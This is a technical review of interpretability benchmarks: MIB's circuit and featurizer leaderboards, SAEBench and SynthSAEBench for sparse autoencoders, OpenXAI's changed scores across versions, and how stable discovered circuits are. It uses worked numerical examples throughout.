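Each example comes with fixed counterfactual inputs. One IOI sentence begins "After Nick and John spent some time at the car dealership" and ends with "Nick offered a nail to", so the model should answer "John". The counterfactual input has the same beginning, but Bob offers the nail, which leaves no correct answer. Activation patching tests a component by running the model on the first sentence and replacing that component's activation with its activation from the second. Mueller and colleagues prefer this to zeroing the activation or adding noise because the component only takes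 values that it would produce on a real sentence. This reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, which grey holes cause in photographs, although a mixture of activations from two sentences can still be unlike anything the network normally computes.

The choice of counterfactual input partly defines the task. Nick and John both appear in the first clause of the original and counterfactual sentences. A component that only detects that the answer should be a name will probably behave the same way in each, so patching it changes nothing and it is left out of the circuit. The circuit therefore contains the components that make the model prefer John to Nick. A counterfactual input about Max and Fred would change the behavior of more of the network and give a different circuit. If entrants could choose their own counterfactual inputs, they would be finding circuits for different tasks.

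### How the circuit methods work

Exact edge patching measures how much each swap changes the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right and wrong answers. It needs a separate run for every edge. Mueller and colleagues excluded any method that took more than a week, so they did not use it on the larger models.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with a slope. For an edge from component u to component v, it estimates the effect as

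(a_u − a′_u) × ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u and a′_u are u's outputs on the original and counterfactual inputs, and the derivative is the slope of m with respect to v's input. One pass through the network gives the slopes for all the edges at once.

An estimate based on the slope at a single point can be badly wrong. Suppose m rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. The activation is 2 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual one, so patching it lowers m by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. The integrated-gradients variants (EAP-IG) average the slope over several points between the two inputs. The slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct drop of 1.

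The benchmark's EAP-IG methods use five steps. EAP-IG-inputs takes these steps once, at the input, but EAP-IG-activations repeats them for each layer, so it needs about 12 times as many passes on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers.

Unlike these methods, which score each edge on its own, mask learning scores edges together. MIB's example, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), gives every edge a probability of belonging to the circuit. During training, UGS patches many edges at once, some of them only partly, and adjusts the probabilities to keep the patched model's predictions close to the original's while retaining as few edges as possible. UGS needs so much memory that the larger models did not fit on an 80-gigabyte graphics card.

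Information flow routes, by contrast, keeps an edge if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next, so it needs no patching.

### The faithfulness ratio and two areas

To run a circuit, the software leaves the activations on its edges alone and patches everything outside it with counterfactual ones. The faithfulness of the circuit is then

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] ÷ [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

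The empty circuit is the model with everything patched. If John's logit exceeds Nick's by 4 in the full model, by 0 in the empty circuit and by 3 in the circuit being scored, then f = 0.75. The value can exceed 1 because some components lower the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. A circuit that leaves them out may have a difference of 5 logits, which gives an f of 1.25. The value can also fall below 0, if the circuit does worse than the empty one.

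Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the components that help the model to do the task, and others want every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. MIB therefore has two scores. Both cover a range of circuit sizes, so that an entrant can't gain by choosing a convenient one. If C_k is the circuit with a proportion k of the model's edges,

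- the circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, is the area under f, where higher is better
- the circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, is the area between f and 1, where 0 is best

In an invented example with four sizes, two methods get these values of f:

| Method | Smallest circuit (size near 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.275 |
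| B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.325 | 0.525 |

The areas come from joining the points with straight lines. For method A's CPR, the three strips have areas of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. Method B scores better on CPR because its circuits favor the right answer much more strongly than the model does, while method A scores better on CMD because its circuits behave more like the model.

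The benchmark uses ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Because the area depends on width, the range from 50% to 100% makes up half of the score, and circuits with 10% of the edges or fewer account for only a tenth. The random baseline scores about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, the same as a method whose circuits recover nothing at any size up to half the edges. A method that recovered nothing at 5% and everything from 10% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.07, which would look excellent in the results table. Researchers usually want much smaller circuits than that, so they would need to see the curve as well as the area.

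### Baseline results for circuits

The table shows both scores for two of the eleven task-model pairs. Node patching, in the last row, scores components rather than edges. In this table, it also uses integrated gradients.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2: CPR | IOI, GPT-2: CMD | Colours, Llama-3.1: CPR | Colours, Llama-3.1: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | – | – |
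| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| UGS | 0.97 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Node patching | 0.76 | 0.27 | 1.87 | 0.33 |

EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average. Node patching, however, has by far the highest CPR on the colour questions and a much worse CMD than any version of EAP, so the situation described with methods A and B also occurs in real results. Node patching usually does poorly because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, which makes small circuits hard to build.

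UGS looks mediocre on CPR because its training keeps the circuit's behaviour close to the model's, which keeps both f and CPR near 1. A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would score 1, less than half of exact patching's score on GPT-2.

The two scores in each row come from different circuits. The software builds the CPR circuits from the edges with the highest scores and the CMD circuits from the edges with the largest absolute scores. On IOI with Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single set of circuits could achieve both, because an average f of 3.20 would put the CMD at 2.20 or more.

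The benchmark also gives better scores to methods that use the same kind of patching as its evaluation. On IOI with GPT-2, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it uses counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it uses average ones. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the evaluation patches in counterfactual activations.

The two scores also disagree in later work. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method, JUNTALEARNER, with MAttr on twelve pairings of task and model. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its f rises above 1. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve pairings is 9.1 for JUNTALEARNER and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs are about 0.24 and 0.92. By CMD, MAttr's circuits are further from the model's behaviour than random circuits usually are, but a leaderboard sorted by CPR would rank MAttr first.

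Some of the CMD columns have little room left for progress. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which changes how EAP computes its gradients, has the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. But on IOI and arithmetic, several older methods already scored 0.01 or less on Llama-3.1. A new method can clearly improve on older ones only on the question-answering tasks, and one of these, the colour task, has just 50 public test questions.

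An area can also hide failures at particular circuit sizes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured f for circuits with 5% of the edges. Of 59 circuits that EAP found, 17 had an f below 0.3 on the kind of data used to find them, and four did no better than the empty circuit.

A higher faithfulness score, f, may not identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods, including EAP and ACDC, on fourteen tasks and obtained 1,680 circuits. It found cases in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on a fuller evaluation, even when both circuits had the same size and came from the same method. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers six kinds of check, including one for whether a method finds similar circuits in fresh samples of the data.

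### Interchange interventions

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a task but not what they represent. MIB's other leaderboard tests claims about what they represent, for example that one part records whether to carry a one in addition. For each task, Mueller and colleagues write a causal model, a short algorithm that the language model might implement. Entrants must then use a featurizer to find one variable of that algorithm inside the network.

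The causal model for addition adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if their sum is 10 or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The base input 17 + 25 gives a carry of 1, and the counterfactual input 30 + 47 gives a carry of 0. If the carry from the second sum replaces the carry in the first, the causal model gets 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 for the tens digit and outputs 32 instead of 42.

The evaluation makes the same exchange in the language model. It runs the model on both sums and uses the featurizer to convert a hidden vector into features. It then replaces the features that supposedly hold the carry with those from 30 + 47 and converts the result back into a hidden vector, from which the model completes its computation. The result counts as a match if the model answers 32 rather than 42. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of input pairs on which the language model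 and the causal model agree after the exchange.

A good score also requires the right counterfactual inputs. Suppose the featurizer has actually found the tens digit of the answer instead of the carry:

| Base input | Counterfactual input | Answer if the carry changes | Answer if the tens digit is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 |

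The second pair doesn't distinguish a carry from the tens digit. Half of the benchmark's addition pairs are like it, and the other half are random. When the researchers used only pairs like the second on Llama-3.1, the swaps seemed to reveal a carry in the middle layers. The swaps failed completely with random pairs, so the features probably represented the tens digit.

The multiple-choice tasks have two variables, the position of the right option and the letter beside it. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, labeled D, in the original question and the third option, labeled F, in the counterfactual input. Swapping in the counterfactual position should make the model answer C, the letter beside the third option in the original question. Swapping in the counterfactual letter should make it answer F. A method that mixed the two variables would give the wrong answer for at least one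 of these swaps.

### Featurizers and their scores

MIB's simplest baseline exchanges the full hidden vector. Another learns a mask that selects some of the vector's individual numbers, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. Two more transform the vector before applying the same kind of mask. One uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has thousands of units that mostly stay at zero.

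Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns directions along which to make the exchange. This can help if, for example, a network stores a concept as the sum of two neurons' activations and something unrelated as their difference.

| Vector | Neurons | Concept (sum) | Unrelated (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | (5, 5) | 10 | 0 |
| After exchanging the first neuron | (5, 1) | 6 | 4 |
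| After exchanging the sum | (6, 4) | 10 | 2 |

Exchanging a neuron gets both wrong, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn the direction for the sum and exchange only that direction. It finds such directions by training on input pairs labelled with the causal model's answers.

The table gives some of the interchange intervention accuracies, in per cent. The first number is the average over the network's layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

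| Method | ARC Easy, Gemma-2: answer letter | ARC Easy, Gemma-2: position | Addition, Llama-3.1: carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 54 (65) |
| Masked neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Masked PCA | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 37 (56) |
| Masked SAE | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 35 (45) |

On the answer letter, DAS beats masked neurons by 88 to 82 when scores are averaged over layers, but trails by 94 to 99 at the best layer. The full vector, the crudest method, scores 100 there. Mueller and colleagues point out that it is guaranteed to succeed at the last layer, because the model is about to output the letter and the exchange replaces everything. A mask can get the same result by selecting nearly every neuron. DAS probably falls short because it could use only half of the vector's dimensions for this variable. The average over layers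 is therefore more informative for the answer letter, since it rewards methods that can separate the letter from other information earlier in the network.

The carry scores should be compared with different baselines. A featurizer that changed nothing would get about half of the random pairs right and none of the others, scoring about 25% overall. One that always copied the tens digit would score a little over 50%. DAS's 54% is therefore weak evidence of a carry variable, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may not have one.

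SAE features scored lower on average than masked neurons in all sixteen combinations of model and variable tested, although the gap on Gemma-2's carry was only one point. The procedure may have lowered their scores. An SAE reconstructs a vector imperfectly, so MIB adds back whatever the SAE missed in the base input. That remainder may contain information about the original answer, which the exchange can't remove.

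For IOI, the causal model predicts a number instead of an answer. Mueller and colleagues fitted it to the results of patching four attention heads in GPT-2 Small, and it predicts the difference between the two names' logits as

0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × token signal

where each signal is 1 normally and −1 after an exchange that reverses it. DAS has the lowest mean squared error for both variables, with 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the token. They take the results as evidence that methods can separate the two signals, but a squared error of 2.08 means that predictions are typically off by about 1.4 logits, and reversing the token signal should move the output by only 1.5. Part of the error would remain even for a perfect featurizer, because the formula predicts the same difference for every sentence.

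### SAEBench

MIB compares SAEs with other featurizers. Developers of SAEs also need to compare them with each other, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a benchmark for that purpose. A basic SAE turns an activation vector x into a longer list of units h, then reconstructs the vector as x̂:

- h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
- x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large values in h, so most units stay at zero. Developers hope each active unit will match one concept, but neither term measures whether it does. For years, developers still judged new designs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active units.

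SAEBench adds seven other metrics to reconstruction:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when x̂ replaces x |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a unit and then use the description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few units can detect a labelled concept, such as sentiment |
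| Feature absorption | Whether the unit for a broad concept fails on cases that narrower units have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some units can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers and leave its language as French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some units removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few units stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
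| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one class's units damages the detection of that class only |

Absorption is a side effect of SAE training. If "pig" has its own unit, the SAE can use one fewer active unit by switching "mammal" off whenever the animal is a pig. The "mammal" unit then looks right on most texts but fails on some for no obvious reason.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with seven designs. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, scored best on five of the eight metrics at the usual numbers of active units. Two other designs reconstructed activations better, so developers who compared only reconstruction would not have chosen Matryoshka. Its advantage on spurious correlation removal (SCR) did not appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, possibly because small models represent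 concepts such as professions less clearly.

In SAEBench's sparse probing task, SAE units detected concepts much better than the same number of raw neurons, whereas in MIB, masked neurons did better than masked SAE features. These results can both be true because SAEBench allows only a few units, which favours a method that represents a concept with a single unit, while MIB's mask can select as many neurons as needed. Even so, simpler methods beat SAEs on several other SAEBench tasks.

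Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and the metrics differ in scale and noise. Noise proved a serious problem for some metrics. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, ran the evaluations five times on one unchanged SAE. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level.

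| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one unit | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 units deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 units deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

With 50 units deleted, one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another on TPP before a single run could distinguish them. When Chanin deleted 500 units, both SCR and TPP scores got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He recommends against using either metric. Matryoshka led on five metrics, including these two, so that result now depends mainly on absorption (which he did not audit), RAVEL and sparse probing.

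He also trained four close variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. This is awkward for developers because the measures that best separate similar SAEs are the ones SAEBench was meant to supplement.

### Synthetic activations

Scoring is difficult partly because nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore replaces the language model with a generator of artificial activations. Its standard version has 16,384 known features, each a random direction. Every activation is a sum of the few active features, plus a constant. Many features belong to trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is, much as "pig" implies "mammal". Because the true directions are known, the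 benchmark can compare them with the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns.

The results confirm that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still learn poor features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores for several designs on this benchmark. A TopK SAE with 20 active units explained 89.7% of the variance in the activations, and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 explained 89.1%. But the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.644 for the TopK SAE and 0.489 for the BatchTopK SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that another design, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the features themselves.

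Chanin used the same generator to test SAEBench's metrics and found that SCR scores were negatively correlated with the SAEs' true quality when many units were deleted. The generator can't test automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. It also assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions, the structure SAEs look for. If language models store some concepts differently, an SAE could do well on the artificial data and still miss those concepts.

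### Supplying the causal model

Entrants to MIB's featurizer leaderboard look for a specified variable, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this presumes the variable exists in the model. When every method scores badly on the carry in addition, either the methods are too weak or the model adds numbers in some other way, and the scores don't show which. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the carry might also exist in a form that their mostly linear methods can't pick out.

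Supplying the variable also changes what MIB's ranking measures. DAS trains on the causal model's answers, so its first place shows that it is good at finding a concept someone has already specified. An SAE learns its features without information about any task, and MIB supplies the variable only when training the mask. Researchers testing a hypothesis about a model can reasonably follow MIB's ranking, but those looking for unexpected behaviour have no causal model to give DAS, and MIB does not test whether SAEs would lead them to the right hypothesis. Most SAEBench metrics don't test this either, because they use concepts that people have labelled in advance. Automated interpretability is an exception, since it starts from the units and produces descriptions of them.

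A high score confirms only part of the algorithm. Each test covers one variable, so a language model could pass the test for the position of the right option and then use that position in a way the causal model doesn't describe. MIB also discards examples that the language model gets wrong, so explaining the model's mistakes can't improve a score.

A more flexible featurizer is more likely to produce a false discovery. Arad and colleagues report that non-linear extensions of DAS outperformed it in the 2025 shared task, but warn that such featurizers can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. The featurizer may have learned to compute the variable itself. One control would be to train the same featurizer on a network with random weights. If it scored nearly as well there, its score on the trained model would be poor evidence that the model uses the variable.

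## Why the same benchmark can give different scores

A leaderboard's scores can change almost completely while its name, datasets and list of metrics stay the same, as happened with OpenXAI. Agarwal and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in June 2022 and later revised it, and the two versions report very different results for the same explainers on the same datasets.

### OpenXAI in June 2022 and now

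All scores in this table are for logistic regression. Sign agreement is the share of top features that the explainer and the answer key have in common and give the same sign. The stability scores are relative input stability (RIS) on a logarithmic scale.

| | June 2022 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient, sign agreement on HELOC | 0.469 | 1.000 |
| LIME, sign agreement on HELOC | 0.929 | 0.910 |
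| SmoothGrad, PGI on HELOC | 0.177 (first alone) | 0.076 (joint first of four) |
| LIME, PGI on HELOC | 0.104 | 0.076 (joint first of four) |
| SmoothGrad, RIS on German Credit | −4.780 | 8.87 |
| Best stability score | Closest to zero | Lowest |
| People scored per dataset | All in the test set | First 1,000 in the test set |
| Explainer settings | Defaults | Chosen values |
| Rows in COMPAS | 18,876 | 6,172 |

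In the first version, LIME appeared far better than vanilla gradient at telling whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, but in the current version it appears slightly worse, even though neither method's definition had changed.

The last three rows are documented differences, but two of them can't explain much. HELOC's test set has about 1,974 applicants, so the current version scores roughly half of them. Sign agreement runs from 0 to 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 people is at most 0.016. Choosing different applicants could not plausibly move a score from 0.469 to 1.000. The change to COMPAS greatly affects COMPAS scores but has no effect on HELOC or German Credit.

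The settings are a more likely cause, although "default" is ambiguous. The current appendix also calls its settings defaults, but several are OpenXAI's own. For example, LIME's Python package normally divides continuous features into ranges and samples from the whole dataset, while OpenXAI keeps the features continuous and samples close to the applicant. LIME's rank correlation with the coefficients fell from 0.994 to 0.946 on HELOC, so its explanations did change, most likely because of new settings.

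### What the old scores imply about the code

Readers have to infer the other causes from the numbers. The highest agreement scores for HELOC in the first version were 0.957, which is 22/23. HELOC has 23 features, so the cut-off K runs from 1 to 23, a range of width 22. An explainer that agreed perfectly with the answer key at every K would have an area of 22 under its curve. Dividing that area by 23 gives 0.957, so a perfect explainer apparently could not score 1. LIME's 0.929 was therefore about 97% of the maximum.

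The current maximum is 1.000, and the scores seem to cover only values of K up to a quarter of the features. The random baseline's feature agreement already suggested this, and its prediction gaps are consistent with it. If the software used every K, a random ranking would score about the same on PGI and PGU, because both would perturb small and large groups of features equally often. Its published scores are 0.039 on PGI and 0.098 on PGU. The effect of independent noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of features perturbed, so perturbing 1 to 6 features for PGI and the other 22 to 17 for PGU should make the PGU score about 2.4 times the PGI score, which is close to the published ratio of 2.5.

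Both versions describe an average over all values of K. The first also lists the top 25% among its settings, although its ceiling of 0.957 is consistent with averaging over all 23 cut-offs. The range of K makes a large difference to the scores of weak explainers. Including large values of K raises every explainer's feature agreement, because at K = 23 every explainer shares all the features with the answer key.

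Vanilla gradient's 0.469 has a different explanation. A classifier with two outputs has a gradient for each class, and the two have opposite signs. If the software took the gradient for whichever class the model predicted, all the signs would be right for applicants predicted to be in one class and wrong for the rest. If 49% of applicants were in the first group, sign agreement would be 0.49 × 0.957 = 0.469. That percentage is plausible because HELOC's two classes are about equal in size.

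The PGI results count against another possible explanation, that the software dropped the signs. Captum's gradient function returns absolute values by default, which could also make about half the signs wrong. But absolute values would have ranked vanilla gradient's features by the size of their coefficients, and no other ranking does noticeably better on PGI for a linear model. Vanilla gradient would then have tied with SmoothGrad, whereas SmoothGrad led alone.

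That lead is suspicious in itself, because SmoothGrad and vanilla gradient rank the features of a logistic regression in the same order. LIME's result is stranger. Its PGI was below the random baseline's, even though its ranking was almost identical to that of the coefficients. A likely cause is that the software ranked features by their signed values, which puts a large negative attribution last. Suppose the coefficients are −3, 1 and 0.5, K is 1 and every perturbation is 0.1 in size:

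| Ranking | Coefficient of the top feature | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| By absolute value | −3 | 0.30 |
| By signed value | 1 | 0.10 |
| At random | Any of the three | 0.15 on average |

Here, even a perfect explanation scores worse than guessing when its attributions are ranked by signed value. SmoothGrad would not have been affected if its attributions, unlike those of the other methods, were all positive. This is a guess, but running the 2022 code would show whether it is right.

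### From −4.780 to 8.87

SmoothGrad's stability score changed even more. If these are natural logarithms, its RIS rose by a factor of about 850,000. The formula had changed as well. The older one compares the percentage change in each attribution with the percentage change in each feature. The formula in the current paper compares overall sizes:

RIS = (‖x‖ / ‖e‖) × the largest value of ‖e − e′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

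The text beside the printed formula still mentions percentage changes and a safeguard against division by zero, but the formula contains neither. The two formulas can give very different scores. In the earlier example, where one attribution rose from 0.001 to 0.011, the old formula gave an RIS of 707. The new one gives 0.5 because the other attribution was 2.0, so the explanation as a whole hardly changed.

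In that example the new formula lowers the score, so it doesn't explain why SmoothGrad's went up, but the size of the noise may. When the current version measures stability, it adds noise to the input with a standard deviation of 0.00001, while the default in OpenXAI's perturbation code is 0.05. If the first version used that default, the new noise is 5,000 times smaller. For an explainer whose attributions vary by a fixed amount from run to run, that alone would raise the logarithm of RIS by 8.5.

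Fixing the random seed does not seem to have made SmoothGrad's explanations comparable. The current settings give every explainer a seed of 0. If SmoothGrad had used the same random noise for x and x′, its explanations would have changed almost as smoothly as vanilla gradient's, which score −0.01 on German Credit. SmoothGrad's score of 8.87 implies that the two inputs received different noise, perhaps because the software sets the seed once and then explains many inputs in a row.

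The ranking also depends on the rule for choosing the winner. In the current scores for German Credit, Integrated Gradients has an RIS of −0.78 and vanilla gradient has −0.01. Integrated Gradients wins under the current rule, which favors the lowest score, but vanilla gradient would win under the 2022 rule, which favored the score closest to zero. On a logarithmic scale, zero means that the explanation and the input changed by the same proportion, so the 2022 rule rewarded proportionate change, while the current rule rewards as little change in the explanation as possible.

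### Choices that a metric's name leaves open

The same name can cover several calculations on other benchmarks too. The fill-in value in a deletion test can decide whether gradient times input or vanilla gradient comes first, as Picard and colleagues proved for linear models. The size of the noise can do the same for models that aren't linear. Suppose feature 1 raises the output by 2 per unit but stops having any effect after the first 0.05, while feature 2 raises it by 0.5 per unit without limit:

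| Increase in the feature | Effect of feature 1 | Effect of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

An explainer that ranks feature 1 first gets the better score with small noise and the worse one with large noise. Neither amount is right in general, since small noise tests the effect of a slight change to an application and large noise tests what would happen to a very different applicant.

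Categorical features need their own rule because adding 0.1 to a category such as marital status is meaningless. For PGI, OpenXAI flips discrete features at random with a probability of 0.1 × √(2/π), or about 8%, which makes the expected size of the change the same as for continuous features. But discrete features change rarely and by a large amount, while continuous features change slightly every time, so a non-linear model can still respond to them very differently. The perturbation code defaults to a standard deviation of 0.05 and a flip rate of 3%, but matching the expected changes would require a flip rate of about 4%. A user who keeps the defaults therefore runs a slightly different test.

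Normalisation can turn a bad infidelity score into a perfect one. In the earlier example, attributions of 6 and 2 had an infidelity of 12.96 because they were ten times too large. Captum's version of infidelity has an option, off by default, that rescales the attributions to best fit the output changes before computing the error. With this option on, the same attributions score zero. Two papers could therefore both report "infidelity, computed with Captum" but have calculated it differently.

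Libraries also compute different things under the same method name. The best measured example is the normalisation step that made Captum's DeepLIFT fail a test in XAI-Units. OpenXAI's "SHAP" is Captum's KernelSHAP with 500 samples, which cover only a tiny fraction of the possible groups of HELOC's features. More samples would bring it closer to the true Shapley values and might well change its score. Quantus, a library that mainly supplies metrics, has stability measures that Agarwal and colleagues call outdated. Stability scores from Quantus and OpenXAI are therefore not on the same scale and can't be used to check each other.

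Published descriptions often leave gaps even when researchers try to be thorough. Agarwal and colleagues release their code, model weights and a file of settings, which is more than many papers do. But their summary table lists 5,000 rows for the synthetic dataset, while the settings for generating it give 1,000. The usual share of data held out for testing is 20%, but those settings use 25%. The caption to the Pima diabetes results, like the one for German Credit, gives 1,000 test instances, but the whole Pima dataset covers only 768 people. Someone rebuilding the benchmark from the paper would have to guess which figures to follow.

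### What a standard error leaves out

OpenXAI reports each score with a standard error, and many of these round to zero. These small errors don't reflect changes between versions. LIME's sign agreement on HELOC was 0.929 in the first version and is 0.910 ± 0.00 in the current one.

The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across applicants and n is the number of applicants. It estimates how far the average would move if the researchers tested another random sample of similar people with the same model, explainer and code. If the other sources of variation are independent, the variance of a score is closer to

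s²/n + variance from retraining the model + variance from resampling the training data + variance from the explainer's random sampling

Testing more people shrinks only the first term, and the second can be large. Across Lee and colleagues' five retrained networks, the scores for Integrated Gradients had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Suppose the scores for individual pictures had a standard deviation of 30 points and a leaderboard tested one network on 1,000 pictures. The standard error would be just under one point, but retraining the network could easily move the score by 20 points.

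A leaderboard with fixed weights doesn't show this variation, though it still exists. Fixed weights are enough to test whether one explainer beats another on the published network, but testing whether it is better for networks of that kind requires several networks. OpenXAI's training procedure keeps the weights from the pass through the data that gave the best test accuracy, excluding the first few passes and subject to some limits. A different split of the data could therefore change the chosen weights as well as the people in the test set.

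Settings are harder to include in the formula, because researchers choose them deliberately and there is no natural distribution to sample from. Reporting the range of scores across reasonable settings is more informative.

Standard errors can also make a comparison look less certain than it is. Suppose two explainers score 0.30 and 0.28 on the same applicants, each with a standard error of 0.02. If the first scored about 0.02 higher for nearly every applicant, the gap is very reliable for that model, even though it is no larger than either standard error. Readers can check this only if they have the scores for individual applicants.

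### One model and a hundred circuits

The most systematic measurements of this variation come from circuit discovery. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. A method scores each edge on a set of examples, averages the scores and keeps the best edges, so different examples can give a different circuit.

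The study tested edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants on GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a year so that it is later than another year in the prompt. For each combination, the study drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are datasets sampled at random with replacement from the original, and ran the whole discovery procedure on each.

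Each cell of this table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits, followed by the average circuit error. Overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 20 edges each, ten of them shared, score 10/30 = 0.33. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

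| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2 | Llama-3.2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.66 | 0.34, 0.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00, 0.08 | 0.66, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.75 |
| Greater-Than | – | 0.42, 0.21 | 0.33, 0.21 |

GPT-2 Small gave the same circuit for subject-verb agreement every time, but most of the other circuits varied widely. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, and no other combination in the table reaches that. Higher overlap doesn't guarantee that a circuit matches the full model. The Llama circuits for subject-verb agreement overlapped more than those for Greater-Than, yet they gave a different answer from the full model on at least three-quarters of the inputs.

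Some of the instability arises because an edge's effect varies between inputs. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of swapping an edge typically had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging should reduce this noise considerably, since over 100 examples a standard deviation equal to the mean leaves an uncertainty of only about 10% in the average. But selecting the final edges can amplify the remaining noise. If a method keeps 20 edges and the 15th to the 30th have almost equal scores, a little noise will change which of them it keeps.

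The choice of new data affects the scores in a puzzling way. Average overlap was 0.56 when the researchers resampled the old examples, 0.79 when they drew new ones from a generator, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Average circuit error was 0.44, 0.30 and 0.15, respectively. The 0.15 is misleading because it leaves out subject-verb agreement, which had the highest errors but no paraphrases. On the five combinations common to all three tests, the errors were 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15.

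Even so, resampling the same sentences should not produce so much more error than using new ones. For Llama-3.2 on IOI, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new data. Méloux and colleagues attribute the poor bootstrap results to sensitivity to the particular examples. The gap is so large that the experiments may also have differed in some other way, such as the number of examples.

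Settings had a similarly large effect. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, seven configurations of EAP produced circuits of 10 to 33 edges. Six of these circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but one of the six, with 10 edges, shared only about three with the 28-edge reference circuit. On IOI, two configurations found the same six edges, but the circuit's error was 0.69 under one and 0.82 under the other, probably because they put different activations in the rest of the network when running the circuit.

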